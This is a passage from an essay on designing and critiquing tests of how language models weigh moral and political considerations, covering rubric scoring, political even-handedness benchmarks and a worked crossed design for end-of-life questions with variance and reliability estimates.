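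This is good evidence that irrelevant text doesn't distract recent models from the subject, but weaker evidence that they identify what matters most. Lists for unrelated cases are an easy standard to beat, and a model that dropped the one decisive feature from a list of ten would lose little similarity. A model that listed "honesty, fairness and harm" for every case would get a perfect score, as the researchers acknowledge. The study also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether the newer models would do better than the public on the earlier cases.

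Noticing the same considerations doesn't guarantee the same decision, either. The anecdotes in the follow-up came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which measured the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and three small models. Unpleasant anecdotes, such as one about a foul smell, made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely on average to choose the right action in clear-cut cases. In dilemmas without a clear answer, the anecdotes shifted the four models' choices by an average of 10 to 21 points.

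Shaw and colleagues also had the models judge longer disputes from Reddit and give brief reasons. The anecdotes shifted the probability of some verdicts by up to 28 points on average, but the moral values in the written reasons did not vary significantly. A model may therefore change its verdict while citing the same values, and a tester who grades only the reasons would miss the change.

### Scoring against a rubric

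A tester can use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, to grade how a model weighs considerations as well as whether it notices them. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, has rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each rubric has 23 criteria on average. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, explains how the considerations interact, helps the person act, and avoids harmful advice.

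Experts gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). On a scale from 0 to 100, the score works like this, with minus signs ignored when adding up the weights:

score = 100 × weight of the criteria handled correctly / total weight

In the care-home case, a rubric might include considering the parent's wishes (+3), comparing the move with care at home (+2), and advising the family to trick the parent into moving (−3). An answer that considers the parent's wishes, omits care at home and avoids the bad advice gets 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. Its decisions matched expert labels with an F1 score of at least 0.76 in each category the researchers checked. Two experts who graded the same answers agreed with a kappa of 0.75.

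The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favoured one verdict. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for an assigned conclusion and another group argued for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could be due to chance. Deliberately weaker arguments did score differently from strong ones. This is the most direct evidence that graders can reward good reasoning without requiring a particular answer. However, these scores are averages, so rubrics that favoured opposite sides in different dilemmas could cancel out.

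Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so a second version of the score divides it by the average answer length in thousands of characters. A model whose answers average 2,000 characters loses half its score. This discourages padding but also penalises thoroughness, and how much brevity matters depends on the use.

The wording of the criteria matters even more. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) rescored answers from 13 models using revised MoReBench criteria. GPT-5.4 judged 44 per cent of the original criteria too specific, contrary to MoReBench's instruction that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria, and another model reviewed the changes. The average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

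Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original scores underestimated the models. That seems right if the experts' criteria required a particular line of argument. But the rewriting may have made the test too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on the new version, almost the same as GPT-5.4 at 89.9. Because models rewrote the criteria, the new wording may also suit the way models write. Neither average shows how models compare with people, since no people wrote answers to the same prompts.

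In another experiment, the models wrote the rubrics themselves. Rubrics from three leading models included 84 to 89 per cent of the experts' points, weighted by importance. Llama 3.1 8B's rubrics included 86 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although Llama's ordinary answers scored far lower. Listing considerations is evidently easier than using them in a coherent answer.

Graders also bring their own values to the rubrics, so what counts as good moral reasoning depends on who writes the rubric. Zhu and Lazar compared the criteria that appeared only in the experts' rubrics with those that appeared only in the models', across 100 dilemmas and 11 models. Among these, 597 from the models and 103 from the experts were about framing the dilemma in a balanced way, while 31 from the models and 101 from the experts were about general duties and rights.

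*Governing AI through character* makes a related criticism of AI companies. It uses the term "moral compression" for turning disagreements into a portable principle, label or score, and argues that a company's own judgements enter through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. A published rubric doesn't remove those judgements, but critics can dispute it one criterion at a time, which they can't do with an answer key that lists only verdicts.

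### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A rubric grades what a model writes, which may not be what determined its answer, as Freedman and Toni found. Lazar accepts that current models can easily produce justifications for any side of a problem. MoReBench tries to get closer to what determined the answer by grading the reasoning a model writes before it. But the developers of many commercial models release only a summary of that reasoning.

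How serious this is depends on the purpose of the test. Someone deciding about a care home can check the stated reasons and benefit from good ones, even if those reasons played no part in producing the recommendation. For a company that wants to predict how an AI agent will act unsupervised, stated reasons are much weaker evidence. Instead of relying on them, a tester can change the facts. If the model's answer gives the stove incidents as the reason for recommending the care home, the tester can remove them and ask again. An unchanged recommendation suggests that the incidents were not essential to it, though there may have been other good reasons for it.

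Lazar's preferred remedy is to test whether a model's judgements are consistent across many cases. A model can easily invent a convenient principle for one case, but the same principle may give awkward results in the next. This test is also harder to pass, as Ajayi and colleagues found using series of progressively better options. It still allows different moral outlooks, because a consistent libertarian and a consistent socialist could both do well.

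### Even-handedness in politics

Developers have tried to grade political balance directly. OpenAI published its test in October 2025, and Anthropic published an automated version of its own test in November. Fortune (2025) describes the political setting as a Trump administration campaign against what it called "woke AI".

OpenAI tests its models with prompts meant to represent what people ask ChatGPT and scores the replies on several axes of bias, which it derived from biases it had observed in its models. The test covers only text, leaves out answers that rely on web search, and began with US English. Early results suggested that the main kinds of bias were the same in other regions. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models.

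Anthropic compares replies to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. A pair might ask for an essay arguing that the rich should pay more tax and another arguing that they should pay less. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, the test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including formal essays, humour and analytical questions. AI graders apply three criteria:

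- even-handedness: whether both requests get equally full and engaged replies, rather than three paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other
- opposing perspectives: whether a reply acknowledges counterarguments
- refusals: whether the model does what the user asked or avoids the topic

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent on even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Grok 4 96 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97. With 1,350 pairs, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Although Claude graded the replies, the test doesn't obviously favour its maker, Anthropic, because two competitors' models scored higher than Anthropic's own.

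The choice of grader can still matter. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded a subsample of 250 prompts as a check. It differed most from the main grader on Llama 4's replies. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair is even-handed depends on whether fairness means a similar tone or equal help.

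The two companies' results are not comparable because their tests use different prompts and measure different things. OpenAI's test is better suited to finding a slant in everyday replies. Anthropic's can detect whether people on one side get worse help, as when GPT-4o-mini was less able to write wholly critical texts on issues it favoured. But comparing paired replies can't detect faults that both share, so two equally shallow essays on tax would count as even-handed.

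### When balance is the wrong standard

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its own standard, which Fortune quotes, is to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". This works for a question such as how much to tax the rich, but not for whether vaccines cause autism, because two equally persuasive essays would mislead readers about the evidence.

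Many political questions combine facts and values. Whether human activity is warming the climate has a well-supported answer, while whether to tax carbon also depends on how people weigh present costs against future harm. A tester can grade answers to the first question for accuracy and answers to the second for balance, but someone has to decide which issues are factual, and people who reject the science will call the result biased.

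Whether a reply should include opposing perspectives also depends on the user's purpose. A student who asks whether a tax cut is a good idea needs counterarguments. A speechwriter who asks for the best case for the tax cut may not want them, so a reply that leaves them out can serve the speechwriter better but score lower for opposing perspectives.

An active political dispute also does not show that both sides deserve equal treatment. American politicians were divided over slavery in 1850, and a model that wrote equally thorough and sympathetic essays for both sides would have met a standard of balance based on the politics of the day. Limiting balance to reasonable views avoids this result, but it requires a moral judgement about which views are reasonable.

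## How to design a broader test

A broader test varies several conditions at once on a single subject, then checks its results against conversations that were not used to build it. This section uses the example of how an assistant weighs personal autonomy against protection from harm when people ask about the end of life. For instance, a man with kidney failure may want to stop dialysis, while his daughter asks the assistant how to change his mind. Many such cases involve contested values. The example's figures are hypothetical.

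### The claim and the situations

The tester first writes down the claim the test should support. "The assistant respects autonomy" is too broad. A testable version is "When an adult who understands the consequences has decided to refuse or stop treatment, the assistant usually supports that decision, even if it will probably shorten the person's life." The tester also lists the uses the claim covers, here general chat in English and a hospital's patient-information service. The claim excludes assisted dying, children and people who can't make their own decisions. Finally, the tester states in advance what would count against the claim, such as support in fewer than half of the replies, so that they can't redefine "usually" later.

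Autonomy and protection need equally specific definitions. In this test, a reply favours autonomy if it helps the person carry out the decision or advises relatives to accept it. It favours protection if it tries to change, delay or override the decision. Asking whether the person has talked to a doctor counts as neither, because people who favour either value would ask that.

Writers who think alike tend to leave out facts that matter to the other side. The tester therefore collects cases from people with opposing views, such as disability-rights advocates who worry about pressure on ill people, campaigners for the right to refuse treatment, hospice nurses, chaplains and bereaved relatives. They have to agree that a case is realistic and its description isn't slanted, but not on what the assistant should say. Each side writes the reply it would consider best. The tester then draws 12 situations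 at random from the pool, making sure they vary in who is asking, how long the patient is likely to live and whether relatives object.

A few control cases, in addition to the 12, check whether the assistant responds to a fact that should matter. In one, the man with kidney failure is under pressure from a relative who will inherit his house, and almost everyone would want the assistant to slow the decision down. An assistant that supports his decision as often in this version as in the original may simply be agreeing with whatever the patient has decided.

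### Crossing the conditions

In a *crossed* design, the tester runs every combination of conditions. This can reveal effects that changing one condition at a time would miss, such as a model becoming protective only when it writes free-form answers for the hospital.

| Condition | Versions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | cases drawn from the pool | 12 |
| Wording | different ways of asking the same thing | 4 |
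| Order | either side's reply listed first | 2 |
| Format | forced choice, choice with neutral options, free answer | 3 |
| Setting | new chat, tenth turn of a chat, drafting for the hospital | 3 |
| Repeat | identical runs | 5 |

The test requires 3,600 calls per model. Multiplying these numbers gives 4,320, but free answers have no options to reorder, so there are five combinations of format and order instead of six.

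The wordings can represent the target population or test whether an answer stays the same. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring which sources AI answers mention, recommends specifying which variations serve each purpose. "Dad wants to stop dialysis, how do I talk him out of it?" is realistic, but it asks for help with one side, so it belongs in a separate condition, not among four supposedly equivalent wordings. Kishore suggests having two experts confirm that paraphrases are equivalent before collecting data. He also suggests using six to ten paraphrases for a stable estimate of how much wording matters, so four is a minimum.

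The neutral options should include "it depends", "neither" and space to propose another course of action, because a daughter could also ask for a meeting with the kidney team. The design keeps the forced choice so that the tester can see what it adds.

A change of setting can alter the format without the tester noticing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored replies. The models were tested both directly and through three kinds of software that break a task into several model calls. Two of the three changed the overall safety score by less than one percentage point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. It had split up the questions and dropped the answer options from most of the pieces, so the models were often answering an open question. Testers should save the exact text that reaches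 the model in each setting.

### Refusals and scorers

Excluding refusals from the results can make very different models look alike. Suppose model A supports the patient's decision in 60 per cent of replies, favours protection in 10 per cent and takes no side in the rest. Model B supports the decision in 6 per cent, favours protection in 1 per cent and refuses to answer in 93 per cent. Among replies that take a side, both models support the patient's decision about 86 per cent of the time, but a patient would have very different experiences with them.

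Refusals also depend on the prompt format. In Hung's study of AI preferences, 92.3 per cent of replies were usable when a points game described costs in words, but only 71.9 per cent were when the prompt asked for an exchange rate. Counting refusals as protective would also be a mistake because, as Didenko and colleagues point out, they partly reflect regulations and safety policies, which differ between countries. The tester should report refusals as a separate category, broken down by format and setting.

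The plan produces 720 free answers per model. Three scoring models from different developers classify each answer as supporting autonomy, favouring protection, taking no side or refusing. The tester also has them classify the replies that each side wrote for the choice formats. If a scorer misclassifies those, the fault is probably in the scorer rather than the model under test. Simple scoring rules are risky. Gringras found that detecting refusals with keywords instead of a model judge would have changed the conclusion in four of five exploratory findings, and in some cases reversed it.

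People from both sides then classify a random 120 of the free answers, with three people per answer. In Kishore's simulated data, one human rater had a reliability of 0.69 and the average of three had 0.87. If campaigners and disability advocates classify the same answers differently, the tester should report both sets of results, because the disagreement is about what counts as protection. The tester can use rubrics to grade the reasons separately.

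Testers should check a scorer for bias even when it agrees with people on average. Kishore's simulated scores correlated at 0.88 with the human average but were biased towards longer texts. Kishore detected the bias by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. For end-of-life questions, testers should also check whether the gap grows with warmth, because a scorer could score a gentle tone as support.

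### Where to spend the calls

A small pilot shows which conditions cause the most variation. Suppose that a pilot of free answers in new chats finds that 76 per cent support the patient's decision. Scoring support as 1 and anything else as 0, the tester estimates four variances: 0.06 between situations, 0.004 between wordings, 0.02 for particular combinations of the two, and 0.10 between identical runs. With S situations, W wordings and R repeats, the standard error of the average is:

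SE = √(0.06/S + 0.004/W + 0.02/(S × W) + 0.10/(S × W × R))

| Situations | Wordings | Repeats | Calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 48 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 240 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 4 | 10 | 480 | 8.1 |
| 12 | 8 | 5 | 480 | 7.7 |
| 24 | 4 | 5 | 480 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 240 | 5.0 |

Variation between runs is the largest of the four, but adding repeats helps least because it reduces only the run-to-run part of the error, which is already small after 48 different prompts. In the full plan, cutting the repeats from five to two would allow 30 situations instead of 12 with the same 3,600 calls. The standard error for free answers in one setting would then fall from 8.3 to 6.0 points.

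The best way to allocate calls differs between tests, so a pilot is worth running. In Messing's safety data, where the judges caused most of the variation, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original design but reduced the error by only another 5 per cent. On a test of general knowledge, the questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using a pilot to divide the same budget.

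Tests of people can also be limited more by the number of tasks than by the number of raters. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) had students complete online reasoning tasks, usually one each, which three raters marked. The generalisability coefficient was about 0.4 for two of the three scores, and averaging four tasks per student would raise it to 0.70.

Models also differ in how much their answers vary between runs. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), consistency over ten runs was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on a vaccine question and at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A pilot should therefore include every model in the test.

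### A figure that should not settle the matter

Didenko and colleagues support the case against repeats with a result they attribute to Żatuchin. In that model, using 20 repeats instead of one raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Their reference list omits the source, which is probably an earlier version of Żatuchin's (2026) *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*. That paper is about brands rather than values. Three AI services answered questions about 20 brands in eight languages, and a program scored the tone of 12,933 replies.

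In the current, corrected version, Żatuchin has removed the calculation of how to divide calls between repeats and other conditions. The calculation extrapolated beyond the three prompts that had repeats and gave no margin of error. The scores are also doubtful, because English accounted for 591 of the 668 negative scores and was the only one of the eight languages in the data used to train the program to recognise sentiment. The variances that remain in the paper still imply a small benefit, from about 0.26 to 0.27 with all eight languages, three services and 15 prompts, but this is weak evidence about value tests. Hung's projections for AI preferences are more relevant, and they also favour adding instruments over adding repeats.

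No fixed number of repeats suits every test, either. In a second correction, Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, withdrew earlier recommendations because they rested on synthetic data, and replaced them with a rule based on a pilot. To distinguish between prompts with a coefficient of 0.80, the number of runs per prompt is:

runs = 4 × variance between runs / variance between prompts

One run was enough for 250 different questions about brands. Five versions of a single question about gifts needed an estimated 56 runs, and there was too little data to set an upper limit. Telling very similar prompts apart takes many runs, but a tester who wants to know about a value in general rarely needs to do so.

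### Predicting new conversations

The tester also sets aside conversations that nobody used to write or revise the test. Nurses, relatives and other volunteers could each discuss a case with the assistant in their own words, without seeing the test questions. Real conversations would be better still, provided users agreed to share them. Before reading the assistant's replies, the tester uses the test results to predict how likely it is to support the patient's decision in each conversation.

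The *Brier score* is a simple measure of accuracy. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the assistant supported the decision and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the assistant supports the decision in 76 per cent of the conversations, predicting 76 per cent every time scores 0.18. The test would have to score lower than that, say 0.14, to show that its predictions reflect some of the circumstances that change the assistant's reply.

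The average may be wrong. If the assistant supported the decision in only 55 per cent of the conversations, either the situations were unrepresentative or the test prompts drew unusual replies. The tester can also compare formats and drop forced choices from later versions of the test if they predict the conversations no better than the constant guess.

### Reporting the results

Results for each format and setting should come before any overall average, because an average can hide opposite effects. On one set of questions about flattery, the software that split up questions made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras also calculated a reliability coefficient of 0.25 for a single combined safety score, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be nearly useless or very good. Any such coefficient should appear with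 the design used to calculate it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that reliability depends on the particular comparison, range of conditions and design, not on the benchmark alone.

The margin of error should reflect the number of situations, not the number of replies. In the original plan, each setting has 240 open-ended replies about 12 situations. Treating those replies as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5 points either side of the average. Allowing for variation between situations and wordings widens it to about 18 points either side. Didenko and colleagues avoided treating replies as independent in GYROval, in which most models answered 225 scenarios 30 times each. Counting all 6,750 replies as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

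Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. For this test, the plan would include the claim, the definitions, the main analysis, the treatment of refusals and the rule for predicting the held-out conversations. Hung fixed similar rules in a project repository, including one that required reporting a null result as null, but notes that this is weaker than registering them with a third party. Preregistration doesn't guarantee a valid test. After registering, Gringras realised that the items meant to measure flattery didn't measure it. Gringras kept them as a control and added a new set in a public amendment, which let readers see what had changed.

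The tester should also publish the prompts and raw replies, and record the model version and the dates, because companies can update a model without notice. With the 30-situation plan, a fair summary might then read:

"In new English-language chats about 30 end-of-life situations, Model X supported an informed adult's decision to refuse or stop treatment in 76 per cent of its open-ended answers (95 per cent interval: 64 to 88). It favoured protection in 7 per cent, took no side in 14 per cent and refused to answer in 3 per cent. Support fell to 58 per cent when the model drafted replies for a hospital."

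The situations cover only one kind of decision, so the results would not justify the claim that Model X values autonomy more than protection. A model that supports a patient's decision to stop dialysis may still be very protective about drugs or dangerous sports.

### Cost, comparability and analytic choices

At the average of half a cent per call that Żatuchin uses for short questions, 3,600 test calls and 2,160 scoring calls would cost about $29 per model, though long conversations cost more. Human labor is the main expense. At three minutes each, 360 classifications would take 18 hours, and writing and reviewing the situations would take longer. A small team may have to cover fewer situations and make a narrower claim.

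Another objection is that scores from a test built for one subject can't be compared with published scores. This is a loss, but including a fixed set of questions for every model and every later version of the test would partly make up for it. Using the same prompt for every model still doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Messing cites research in which small changes to the order of the answers moved models by up to eight places in a general-knowledge ranking. If a ranking depends on an arbitrary order, keeping that order fixed makes the ranking repeatable but no more meaningful.

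More conditions give the tester more ways to find a pleasing result, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues' reanalysis of studies that used language models to label data. About 31 per cent of the hypotheses tested led to a wrong conclusion under some choice of model and prompt, and a determined analyst could have reversed 68 per cent of the significant effects. A broad test can make this problem worse if the tester reports only the most convenient combination.

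Choosing the main analysis in advance helps, and a *specification curve* shows how much the results depend on the remaining choices. To make one, the tester repeats the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and displays all the results. Gringras listed 29 choices and calculated a main curve with 18 combinations and an exploratory one with 384. For the end-of-life test, the choices might include which scorer to use, whether to drop ambiguous replies and how to weight the situations. If most combinations put support above half, the claim doesn't depend on one favorable choice. The tester still decides which combinations are reasonable, so critics need the raw data to try others.

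### When a short test is enough

A short test works well as a screen to find large problems before anyone pays for a full study. Suppose a model tells relatives to override a patient's refusal in a third of cases like those in the pool. Twelve varied prompts would have about a 99 per cent chance of catching this at least once. If the model does so in 1 per cent of cases, the chance is only 11 per cent, so the screen will usually miss rare failures. Hung used a short screen for a different purpose, giving each model 50 questions to check that it would engage with the subject at all.

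The 48 prompts are also useful for tracking one known behaviour. For example, a developer who has corrected a model that pressed patients to continue treatment can give the same prompts to the corrected version and the next one to see whether the problem returns. Differences between the prompts don't add error here, because the developer only wants to know whether answers to these prompts have changed. Extra calls are therefore best used to repeat each prompt. With the run-to-run variance of 0.10 from the pilot, the standard error of the difference between versions is 6.5 points with one run per prompt and 2.9 points with five.

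With only one prompt, the developer would need many more repeats. In Żatuchin's simulations of a single prompt under two conditions, five runs per condition detected a large difference less than a quarter of the time, and detecting it 80 per cent of the time took 15 to 25 runs. Developers who use the same prompts for years may also adjust a model until it passes them. Replacing some prompts with each release and keeping the rest for comparison makes this easier to detect.
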